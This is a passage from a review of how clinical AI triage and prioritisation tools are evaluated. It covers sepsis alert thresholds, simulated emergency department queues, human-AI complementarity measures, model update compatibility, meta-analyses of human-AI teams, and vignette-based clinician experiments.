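Here c is the number of places per patient, x is the best share of patients to flag at that capacity, and TPR is the model's sensitivity (true positive rate) when it flags that share. The fraction is how many times as likely a sick patient is to get a place as the average patient, and it is 1 if the model flags patients at random. The average covers the range of capacities the hospital expects. To calculate this average, a hospital needs to know how often staff check patients with and without a flag, which the ordinary AUC does not require.

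The researchers tested the measure on sepsis warnings, using records of 85,160 patient stays at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. They compared version 2 of the Epic sepsis model (AUC 0.826) with their own boosted decision tree model (AUC 0.806). In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients in an eight-hour shift and can check between 10 and 100 of them. An unflagged patient has a 10% chance of prompting a check, and a flagged patient a 60% chance. The researchers drew 8,000 random samples of 200 patients and counted how many of those about to develop sepsis the assistant reached.

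When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model did better than Epic's, despite its lower AUC. Using it, the assistant reached 13.1% more sepsis cases on average and up to 22.8% more. Its OpAUC over this range was 0.39, compared with 0.34 for Epic's model. At these capacities, the best thresholds flag at most 10% of patients, and the researchers' model caught more sepsis cases among the patients it ranked highest. Epic's model had a higher AUC because it performed better further down the ranking, among patients the assistant would not have had time to check.

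The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of model. Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients reached up to 40% fewer cases than the best threshold would have. The hospital would need about 67% more staff time to make up a 40% loss.

These figures depend on behaviour that nobody measured, as the 10% and 60% came from a clinical colleague's estimates. The simulation also gives the two models the same compliance, and assumes that a flag has the same effect whether the patient looks well or ill. A real assistant might follow one model more readily, or ignore flags on patients who are plainly comfortable, and either could change which model performs better. The researchers used their own model to show that ranking models by AUC can lead a hospital to the wrong choice, and one realistic case is enough to show this. They do not recommend the model for clinical use.

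Their model also treats each shift separately, so a patient either gets a place or does not. In an emergency department, patients who miss out stay in the queue, so crowding out means longer waits.

### Simulated departments

A discrete-event simulation creates patients one by one, moves them through a whole department from registration to triage to a doctor, and records how long each one waits. Researchers can then rerun the same simulated day under a different rule for choosing the next patient.

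Some emergency departments could use a rule called accumulating priority, a compromise between urgency and fairness. Patients gain points for every minute since arrival, and more urgent patients gain them faster. If level 2 patients gain four points a minute and level 3 patients gain one, a level 3 patient who arrived 90 minutes ago (90 points) goes ahead of a level 2 patient who arrived 20 minutes ago (80 points). Under strict priority, the level 2 patient would go first, and the level 3 patient could keep waiting for as long as more urgent patients kept arriving.

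Furian, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Selection in an Emergency Department*, tried to improve on this rule with machine learning. In a simulated day, every arrival and consultation length is known in advance, so an optimisation program can work out a nearly perfect schedule, which no doctor could do on a real day. The researchers computed these schedules for many simulated days, recorded the state of the department at each decision, and trained a model to imitate the schedules from that information alone, which included the time of day and the lengths of the other queues.

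The learned rule significantly outperformed accumulating priority in most of the settings tested, meaning that it produced a lower weighted sum of waiting times and missed waiting-time targets. The researchers chose the weights for each triage level. The simulation assumes that triage levels are correct, that no patient deteriorates because of a delay, and that doctors always see the patient the rule selects. It also takes patients within a level in order of arrival, so the learned rule would not help a nurse choose among ten patients at level 3.

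Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, simulated the outpatient department of a district hospital in Jabalpur, India, with six doctors and 368 invented patients. They compared first-come, first-served queuing with a fixed set of triage rules and with an AI system that also checks patients' histories and reassesses everyone in the queue every five minutes.

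| Mean wait by urgency | First come, first served | Fixed rules | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 36.1 min | 0.9 min | 7.5 min |
| High | 31.8 min | 1.1 min | 52.2 min |
| Medium | 32.5 min | 9.0 min | 102.2 min |
| Low | 33.8 min | 86.0 min | 142.4 min |
| All patients | 33.1 min | 41.7 min | 77.0 min |

With the AI system, 94.2% of critical patients saw a doctor within 10 minutes, compared with 30.8% under first come, first served and 100% under the fixed rules. High-urgency patients waited longer with the AI system than with no triage, because it upgraded so many people that the high-urgency group grew from 36 to about 178, leaving half the queue with priority.

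The table is unfair to the AI system in one respect, because the groups contain different patients. The fixed rules identified 13 critical patients per session, and the AI system identified about 25. The extra 12 had mild symptoms but a dangerous history, such as minor bleeding in a patient on a blood thinner. The fixed rules would have rated these patients as less urgent, so their waits under those rules do not appear in the "critical" row. A fair comparison would follow the same 25 patients under all three methods.

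The overall mean rose from 33 to 77 minutes even though the number of doctors did not change. Urgent consultations take longer in this simulation (15 minutes for a critical patient and 5 for a low-urgency one), so seeing urgent patients first raises the mean. A rough calculation suggests that reordering alone could not push it much above 45 minutes. Perhaps upgraded patients also received longer consultations, which would add to the doctors' work.

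The results also do not show that the AI can recognise illness. The researchers wrote the hidden dangers into the patients' histories and generated deterioration at random. For the 30 runs summarised in the table, they replaced the language model with a simpler program meant to imitate its decisions.

*In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found at least 886 studies that developed or evaluated these systems over three decades, but fewer than 3% of them simulated the wider care pathway. The review included 21 simulation studies, seven of them in emergency departments. Its search dates from May 2023, so it misses later work such as Chan and Gupta's.

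Only five of the 21 simulations included anything about the staff, such as how fast radiologists read, and only two included the chance that clinicians would see an alert and act on it. None measured an effect on staff, such as burnout. Most simulations tested an algorithm within a hospital's workflow but left out the clinician's decision to accept or override the algorithm's output.

### How clinicians choose from a queue

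Records of clinicians working without AI can test the assumption that staff follow the queue. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied 2.4 million readings at a large radiology practice where doctors were supposed to read scans in order of arrival. The doctors often departed from this order to group similar scans and to read those they expected to finish quickly, and they did so more as they gained experience.

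According to the trade publication Health Imaging, departing from the queue order increased the doctors' reading times by 13%, and the practice could have saved 2,494 hours a year by avoiding it. Scans reached the queues at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of choosing the order from the effect of the scans themselves. Doctors did read faster when similar scans happened to arrive in a row, but *Discretionary Task Ordering* concludes that they lost more time by rearranging the list than they gained from repetition.

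This matters because the waiting-time equations assume that reordering scans does not change how long each one takes. If every reading in the earlier example took 13% longer, or 11.3 minutes instead of 10, the radiologist would be busy 90.4% of the time instead of 80%. Flagged patients would wait 12.5 minutes, still far less than the original 40, but unflagged patients would wait about 130 minutes instead of 47.6. A small loss of speed in a busy department can therefore delay unflagged patients more than the reordering itself does.

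An AI-sorted list might avoid this slowdown, since the software does the rearranging, but a radiologist who kept searching the list for a different scan might still lose time. Researchers who test such a list should therefore measure reading speed as well as how long flagged patients wait.

Pay can also influence the order in which radiologists read scans. West Virginia University's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (2023) describes a study by Bernardo Quiroga and colleagues of more than 2.1 million scans from 62 hospitals. The 115 radiologists who read them worked remotely, chose scans from a shared list and earned a fee for each one. They tended to pick lower-priority scans that paid well for the effort ahead of higher-priority scans that paid less. The scans they neglected were mostly administratively urgent, such as those needed before a patient could go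 home and free a bed. The data do not suggest that they put off medically urgent scans.

Quiroga suggests that the software could hide well-paid routine scans while more pressing ones are close to their deadlines. Radiologists would probably follow the ranking more closely, but only because they would have less choice, and they would lose the chance to notice that a hidden scan ranked as routine is urgent.

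Emergency doctors have discretion too. *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, a study of departments that use the Canadian triage scale, notes that most triage systems do not specify how to choose between patients, either within a level or across levels. The researchers used visit records to estimate how much weight doctors gave to waiting time. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that this weight changed after 13.3 minutes for level 2 patients and 18.9 minutes for level 3. Beyond those points, doctors gave more weight to factors such as acuity, age and type of complaint than to waiting time.

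Under accumulating priority, by contrast, a patient gains as many points in the third hour as in the first. A department that adopted it, or an AI trained to improve on it, would sometimes send doctors a long-waiting patient whom they would have passed over. The doctors might be neglecting that patient, or they might have noticed something the points leave out. Records of past choices cannot show which is true. They also cannot provide the compliance rates that Chan and colleagues had to estimate, because none of these clinicians saw an AI ranking.

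## Measuring the team instead of the model

To learn how clinicians use a ranking, researchers need to record three choices for the same queue: the patient the clinician would have picked alone, the patient the AI put first, and the patient the clinician picked after seeing the AI's choice. They then mark each choice right or wrong against the reference standard. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows that these records are enough to tell whether a team does better than both of its members, and why.

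### One hundred queues

Suppose a dispatch nurse deals with 100 queues of two patients each, and later measurements show which patient in each queue was more urgent. For each queue, the nurse first chooses alone, then sees the AI's choice and makes a final decision.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse right | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Nurse wrong | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

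Working alone, the nurse is right in 65 queues and the AI in 72. They agree in 63 queues and are right in 50 of those. We assume for now that the nurse keeps the shared choice whenever they agree. They disagree in the other 37. Each queue has only two patients to choose from, so either the nurse or the AI must be right in each disagreement, and the team's result depends on how the nurse settles them.

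| How the nurse settles disagreements | Queues right |
|---|---|
| Always keeps own choice | 65 |
| Always follows the AI | 72 |
| Follows the AI in 60%, at random | 50 + 13.2 + 6 = 69.2 |
| Follows the AI in 80% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong | 50 + 17.6 + 9 = 76.6 |
| Always picks whichever is right | 50 + 22 + 15 = 87 |

The ceiling of 87 depends on how many mistakes the nurse and the AI share. If the nurse also got all 28 of the AI's wrong queues wrong, the ceiling would be 72 and the team could not beat the AI. If they shared no mistakes, it would be 100. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes this overlap in its mathematical limits on team performance, as a correlation between human and machine errors. A hospital may therefore gain more from a model that makes different mistakes from its nurses than from a slightly more accurate one that makes the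 same mistakes. Models trained to reproduce nurses' triage levels are likely to make the same mistakes as the nurses.

A team can exceed the ceiling if the nurse reconsiders a choice that the AI shares. When the queue has more than two patients, the nurse might also settle on a third patient whom neither had picked. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out this possibility for any task with more than two answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with a language model improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. Such improvement seems less likely when the nurse sees only a risk score and cannot discuss the case with the model.

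### The condition for complementarity

A team achieves complementarity, which some papers call synergy, if it does better than the clinician alone and better than the AI alone. Let *a* be the share of disagreements in which the nurse follows the AI when it is right, and *b* the share when it is wrong. Then

queues right = 50 + 22a + 15(1 − b)

The team beats the nurse's 65 if

22a > 15b

and beats the AI's 72 if

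15(1 − b) > 22(1 − a)

The first condition holds when the AI's advice corrects more of the nurse's choices than it spoils, and the second holds when the nurse's overrides correct more of the AI's choices than they spoil. With rates of 80% and 40%, the AI's advice corrects 17.6 choices and spoils 6, so the team makes 11.6 more correct choices than the nurse alone. The nurse's overrides correct 9 and spoil 4.4, so the team makes 4.6 more correct choices than the AI alone.

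Campagner and colleagues prove that a team that keeps the answers its clinician and AI agree on achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, the second condition is enough because it implies the first.

A nurse who follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong cannot meet both conditions. Setting *a* and *b* to the same value *c* gives 65 + 7c, which lies between 65 and 72. Following the AI more often moves the team's score closer to the AI's but never above it. The team can beat the AI only if the nurse can sometimes tell when it is wrong.

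Detecting complementarity also takes a large study. Chance could easily produce a gain of 4.6 in 100 queues, and researchers would need about 500 queues for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size over the AI.

### Why compliance is not enough

Compliance, or how often clinicians do what the model suggests, is easy to record, even in live care, as in the Swedish dispatch trial. But it is a poor measure of accuracy. A nurse who follows the AI in 60% of the 37 disagreements could be right in as few as 57.2 queues, by accepting all the wrong advice and rejecting most of the right advice, or in as many as 86.8, by doing the reverse. The same behaviour also counts as 85% compliance if researchers include the 63 queues in which the nurse already agreed with the AI.

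Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so measuring it takes both *a* and *b*. Either rate alone can be perfect even if a nurse never judges the advice. A nurse who always follows the model accepts all of its correct advice, and one who never looks at it rejects all of its wrong advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, raises *b*, while sticking too firmly to one's own first answer lowers *a*.

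Campagner and colleagues define reliance as appropriate when *a* is above 50% and *b* is below 50%. Meeting this definition does not guarantee complementarity. If *a* were 55% and *b* were 45%, the nurse in the example would meet it, but the team would be right in only about 70 queues, fewer than the AI alone.

The researchers applied their conditions to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts in their paper.

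| Diagnosis from | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Followed AI when it alone was right | Followed AI when it alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
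| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

The team outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in the last three studies, the only ones in which the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the colitis study, it did so without appropriate reliance, since clinicians rejected two-thirds of the AI's correct advice. The large gain for spinal X-rays comes from only 12 images, so it may not hold for other images.

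In the studies behind the other four results, I think clinicians fell short of the AI mainly because they stuck to their own first answers. They rejected between 59% and 84% of the correct advice and accepted at most 15% of the wrong advice, so more trust in the AI would probably have helped them. Campagner and colleagues instead call these results a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it.

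The method of measurement may have contributed to this, because people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing the accuracy of separate groups of clinicians with and without the AI, but they would not know which decisions the AI had changed. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI, and clinicians did not choose between patients in any of them.

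### Testing whether clinicians know something the model does not

A nurse can recognise the AI's mistakes more easily with information that the AI lacks, such as a patient's grey skin or a relative's alarm. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for whether clinicians use such information. Their null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where X is the model's inputs, Ŷ is the clinician's decision and Y is the outcome. It means that, among patients with the same inputs, the decision is unrelated to what happens next. The test has four steps:

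1. Pair patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count how many of the clinicians' decisions turned out to be wrong.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the clinicians knew something that the inputs do not contain.

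The researchers tried the test on 3,617 patients with bleeding in the gut at three American emergency departments. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps them by adding up points for eight items, including blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and fainting, with an adjustment for sex. An admission counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

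The doctors were less accurate than the score, but they admitted slightly more of the patients who had a bad outcome. They admitted 86% of all patients, including 99% of those who had a bad outcome, and were right about 55% of patients overall. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 80% of all patients, including 98% of those who had a bad outcome, and been right about 60% overall.

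The swap test, by contrast, suggested that the doctors knew something beyond the nine inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. It made no difference in the rest, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing more than the inputs, swaps should have added and removed errors about equally often. The probability of a result this lopsided by chance was below 0.001.

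So no algorithm limited to those nine inputs could fully replace the doctors' judgement, though one with more inputs might. For example, the score omits blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about. The test does not measure how useful the doctors' extra knowledge is, and here that knowledge affected only 44 pairs in 1,000.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not account for decisions that change the outcome. If being in hospital makes an urgent procedure more likely, the admission decision will predict the procedure even if the doctor had no special insight. They argue that this matters less in their setting because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. In triage the bias could be in the opposite direction, because prompt treatment can prevent the deterioration that would have shown that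 the nurse was right.

When a triage model has hundreds of inputs, hardly any two patients will match on all of them. Researchers could instead pair patients with the same risk score and test whether the nurse's choice between them is better than chance. This would also be closer to the nurse's task, because the AI offers no help in choosing between patients with equal scores.

### Updating a model that clinicians have learned to use

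Clinicians who work with a model for months may learn which patients it ranks well. An update can make that knowledge outdated, even if the new model is more accurate. Spangler and colleagues, for example, retrained their dispatch model twice while it was in use.

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a measure of this disruption. They take every pair of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not, and calculate

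rank-based compatibility = pairs that both models order correctly / pairs that the old model orders correctly

Their small example has 30 such pairs. The old model orders 26 correctly, for an AUC of 0.87, and the new model orders 28 correctly, for an AUC of 0.93. The new model corrects three of the old model's mistakes but gets one new pair wrong. Its compatibility is 0.96 because it keeps 25 of the 26 pairs that the old model ordered correctly.

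The AUCs limit how low the compatibility can fall. If the new model's AUC is at least as high as the old one's, compatibility is at least

(old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

For an update that raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85, this minimum is 0.81. The new model could therefore reverse up to 19% of the pairs that the old one ordered correctly, even though its AUC is higher.

Developers can discourage such reversals by adding a penalty for them to the usual training objective. Ötles and colleagues tested this on intensive care records, predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of the stay. They trained old models on data from 1,000 patients and updated models on data from 5,000 others, and repeated the experiment 40 times. With one setting of the penalty, compatibility averaged 0.966, compared with 0.947 for ordinary updates. This means the updates reversed 3.4% of the pairs the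 old model had ranked correctly, rather than 5.3%. The AUC was 0.009 lower, with a confidence interval from 0.030 lower to 0.011 higher, so the results are consistent with no loss of accuracy but also with a loss large enough to matter.

Nobody yet knows how much compatibility a clinician needs, because the researchers did not test the measure with users. The measure also leaves out the old model's mistakes. Suppose nurses have learned that a model underrates patients with sepsis, so they routinely move them up. An update that fixes the fault could have perfect compatibility, but the nurses would keep moving these patients up and might now place them too high.

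### The most accurate model and the best teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that developers should train a model for the team's performance and not for its own accuracy. They consider a user who either accepts the model's recommendation or ignores it and works on the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Working alone also costs λ points in time and effort. If the user is right with probability *p* when working alone, the best policy is to accept the recommendation whenever the model's confidence is at least

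p − λ / (1 + β)

For a user who is always right alone, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below that, the user ignores the model, so its accuracy in those cases doesn't affect the team's performance.

Two hypothetical models each assess 100 cases. The first is confident in 50 cases and right in 95% of them, and it is right in 70% of the rest, so its accuracy is 82.5%. The second is confident in 70 cases and also right in 95% of them, but it is right in only half of the rest, so its accuracy is 81.5%. The team averages 0.9 points for each case where the model is confident and 0.5 for each case the user solves alone, so it scores 70 points (45 + 25) with the first model and 78 (63 + 15) with the second. The less accurate model is more useful because it leaves the user 20 fewer cases to solve.

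The experiments support the argument less well than the arithmetic does. On an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, training a simple model for the team cut the model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the average points earned from 0.593 to 0.654. On records of intensive care patients, performance on the training objective improved, but the points earned from right and wrong decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The points also fell on the other three real datasets, which concerned loans and reoffending. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the team's points and their training objective, which gives partial credit for confidence in the right answer.

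The experiments also simulated users with formulas that followed the threshold exactly. Real nurses may accept or ignore advice for other reasons, and the researchers warn that accepting every confident recommendation without further thought could be dangerous in practice.

### Dividing the patients between person and algorithm

The teams described so far all need a clinician who can tell when to override the AI. Another approach gives some decisions to the algorithm and the rest to the person, so the person doesn't have to judge the algorithm's answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a system, CoMatch, for assigning patients to appointments.

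In their experiment, 800 people recruited online worked on a fictional hospital's appointments. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with room for two patients each, and the aim was to choose slots that patients were likely to attend. The algorithm first assigned the patients it was most confident about. The participant then had two minutes to place the remaining 5 to 20 patients. Participants saw more accurate attendance estimates than the algorithm used, to imitate a clinician who knows the patients better.

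On average, participants did best when the algorithm placed two patients and they placed the other 18. When they placed all 20 themselves, the results were slightly worse, perhaps because they had too much to do in the time available. The best split varied with skill. The top 40% of participants did best with no help from the algorithm, and the middle 20% did best when it placed five patients. The bottom 40% did best when it placed two, partly because the algorithm on its own was slightly worse than even these participants.

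Once the system has found the best split, it does at least as well on average as either the person or the algorithm alone, because the possible splits include giving all the patients to one of them. The experiment therefore mainly shows how large the gain is and where the best split lies. Both depend on how accurate the researchers made the algorithm's estimates and on the time limit.

A triage service could divide its queue in a similar way, with software placing the clearest cases and a nurse ranking the rest. The nurse would have more time for difficult comparisons, but no one would check the patients the software had placed. CoMatch also adjusts only how many patients are left to the person, and these are always the ones for whom the algorithm's confidence is lowest. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that this would be a bad choice if the confidence were poorly calibrated. In triage,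 the most dangerous case may be a patient rated as low risk with high confidence.

### What meta-analyses of human-AI teams find

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

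The same researchers have since automated the process. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find studies and extract their results, and updates itself as new papers appear. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis. By October 2026 it held 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
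| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better member | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Newer AI has therefore not removed the problem. People do better with AI than without it, but on average the team does worse than its stronger member would alone. The comparison with the stronger member slightly understates how well teams do, because the member that scored higher in an experiment will sometimes have done so by luck. That comparison also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, since most experiments never tested the AI alone and so could not detect complementarity.

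Results varied widely around these averages. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task did better, which fits the idea behind CoMatch, but the studies of these teams may have differed in other ways too. The automated process may also have introduced errors. In samples of 30 papers, a second AI agent made the same decision as the first on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results.

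Experiments may underestimate what teams can achieve because participants have little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis had told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical participant did 30 cases in one session, without practice.

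When participants saw explanations of the AI's advice but no correct answers, teams did worse than their better member by 0.31. When they saw both, teams did better than that member by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study directly compared showing correct answers with withholding them, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. Triage nurses often do not learn what happened to a patient after handover. Experiments that withhold correct answers may therefore reflect current practice quite well but miss what a department could gain by telling its nurses the outcomes.

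Reviews limited to medicine reach similar but less certain conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, found that AI generally helped clinicians but full complementarity was rarer than expected, according to a summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

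*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies. In the two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, help from a model raised scores by an average of 4.9 percentage points, but the predicted range for a new setting was from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

Many medical studies compare clinicians with and without AI but do not test the AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 82% without AI, compared with 79% and 87% with it. We cannot tell from these figures whether the AI alone would have done better than the clinicians using it. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* includes that comparison and reports a sensitivity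 of 83% for unaided readers, 88% for aided readers and 89% for the AI alone, with almost the same specificity for all three. However, only three studies had tested aided readers, and the results for the three groups come from different sets of studies.

Triage makes up a small part of this evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most were about interpreting diagnostic tests and few measured patient outcomes. A clinician can usually judge a scan on its own, but a nurse with one free ambulance has to compare patients. The nurse may rely on an AI's advice differently when moving one patient up means making another wait.

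## Experiments with clinicians on written and simulated cases

Researchers can test how clinicians use AI advice without endangering patients by asking the clinicians to judge written or simulated cases. A written case, or vignette, is a short description of a patient, often with test results or a scan. A simulated case uses a mannequin or an actor in a mock hospital room. The researchers control both the case and the advice, so they can deliberately give wrong advice and count how many clinicians follow it.

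Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, explain how to build such a study. Participants need the information and tools they would have at work, such as the patient's symptoms alongside an X-ray and software to enlarge the image. Specialists should check the cases and the answers that count as correct. Researchers often write the AI's advice themselves and present it as a model's output, so they can control its mistakes exactly.

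### Four experimental designs

In a before-and-after design, a clinician judges a case, sees the AI's advice and then judges the case again. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* used this design with 50 American doctors and a video of a patient with chest pain. Researchers can see exactly which decisions changed, but some doctors might have changed their minds on a second look without any advice.

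In a crossover design, each clinician judges some cases with the AI and others without it. Researchers can then compare each clinician with themselves, so differences in skill between clinicians matter less. Ideally, half the clinicians start with the AI and half without, because people improve with practice and tire towards the end.

Researchers can also randomly assign clinicians to separate groups. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 Japanese doctors read the same 16 vignettes. Eleven doctors had an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each vignette, and the other 11 did not. The doctors without the list never saw any advice, so it could not influence them. But in groups of 11, one or two unusually good doctors can noticeably change the group's average.

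In a multi-reader multi-case design, common in radiology, many clinicians judge the same set of cases. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The results from these 875 surgeon-scan pairings are not independent, because one misleading scan can lead most of the surgeons to err. The analysis therefore has to allow for chance in the choice of both scans and surgeons.

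### How order, cases and planted errors shape the result

The neurosurgeons read the scans first without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the unaided readings came first, practice may explain part of the first increase.

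Advice on earlier cases can also influence answers that are meant to be unaided. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), online participants diagnosed each patient before and after seeing advice from a screening tool. One version of the tool was trained on data with too many cases of dengue fever. As participants worked through the cases, the advice they had already seen began to affect their first answers on new ones. A simple before-and-after comparison would then underestimate the tool's influence.

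The choice of cases can matter even more. An earlier test found that a consumer health chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this was 33 of 64 responses, which came from 16 variations on each of four vignettes, two about asthma and two about a complication of diabetes. No clinicians took part in that test, but an experiment on clinicians with only four emergencies would have the same weakness.

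The share of difficult cases in a test also affects the measured benefit of AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, AI improved emergency specialists' results by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung. If it made no difference on obvious cases, the overall gain would be about 4 points in a test where one case in ten was subtle, and about 21 points where half were.

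The share of wrong advice is another choice that researchers make. If *q* is that share, then

accuracy with AI = (1 − q) × accuracy with right advice + q × accuracy with wrong advice

Lyell and colleagues gave 34 medical students nine cases with chest X-rays. Each student had correct AI advice on three cases, incorrect advice on three and none on three. The students made the right diagnosis in 60% of cases without advice, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice. Half of the advice was wrong, so their average accuracy with AI was 65%. If only a tenth had been wrong, and accuracy with each type of advice had stayed the same, the average would have been 78%.

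This calculation assumes that people treat the AI's advice the same way however often it is wrong. But students may become suspicious if they notice many errors, and may stop checking if they see few. An experiment with many planted errors may therefore underestimate how often clinicians would follow a rare error from a model they have learned to trust.

### A protocol for ranking patients with and without a tool

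In most of these experiments, clinicians diagnose one patient at a time, but Roberts and colleagues designed a study in which clinicians imagine being on call with several patients waiting and decide whom to see first. They aimed to recruit at least 30 hospital clinicians and got 32.

The 20 cases come from the emergency records of adults admitted to a Boston hospital. Each case stops at a moment when staff might call a doctor, such as when a patient gets worse or a scan result arrives. Clinicians see slides with a short handover note, the patient's history and examination, blood results and any scan reports, but not what happened next. The task is therefore closer to prioritisation on a ward than to triage on arrival, when a nurse would have much less information.

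The study compares two tools:

- The Frailty Index-laboratory (FI-lab) is the share of a patient's routine laboratory tests with results outside the normal range. A patient with 12 abnormal results out of 30 would score 0.4. For most patients, a graph compares the current score with a baseline from the past year.
- ETHOS-ARES is the transformer that estimates risk by generating possible futures for a patient. Clinicians see a score and a graph but cannot inspect the reasoning.

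Each clinician goes through three phases:

1. Without a tool, the clinician gives ten patients a severity score from 1 to 5, using decimals, and breaks any ties to put them in strict order. The clinician then ranks the same patients by urgency, from the one to see first to the one who can most safely wait.
2. The clinician repeats these tasks for the other ten patients, this time with the output of one of the tools.
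3. The clinician looks at the other tool's output, fills in a short survey and discusses the tools in an interview of 15 to 25 minutes.

Half of the clinicians start with patients 1 to 10 and half with patients 11 to 20, so each patient has some rankings made with a tool and some made without. But all the clinicians use the tool in the second phase, so practice or tiredness could partly explain any change in how they rank patients.

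#### Comparing two rankings

The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of patients and d is the difference between a patient's places in the two rankings. ρ is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If the clinicians rank five patients A, B, C, D, E and the model ranks them B, A, C, E, D, four patients' places differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

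The researchers average the clinicians' unaided judgements to get a consensus, then compare each tool with the consensus on severity and on urgency. With 20 patients, they have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. Correlations in their pilot ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

Spearman's correlation gives every place in the list the same weight. In the example, swapping only A and B or only D and E gives a correlation of 0.9. The first swap delays the patient who most needs a doctor, while the second affects two patients who can probably wait. A study of prioritisation should therefore also report how often the most urgent patient comes first.

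#### Does the model's ranking look like a clinician's?

The protocol includes a "clinical Turing test", named after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. The researchers measure how far each clinician's answers and the model's answers are from the consensus. They then test whether a statistical classifier can use these distances to identify the model.

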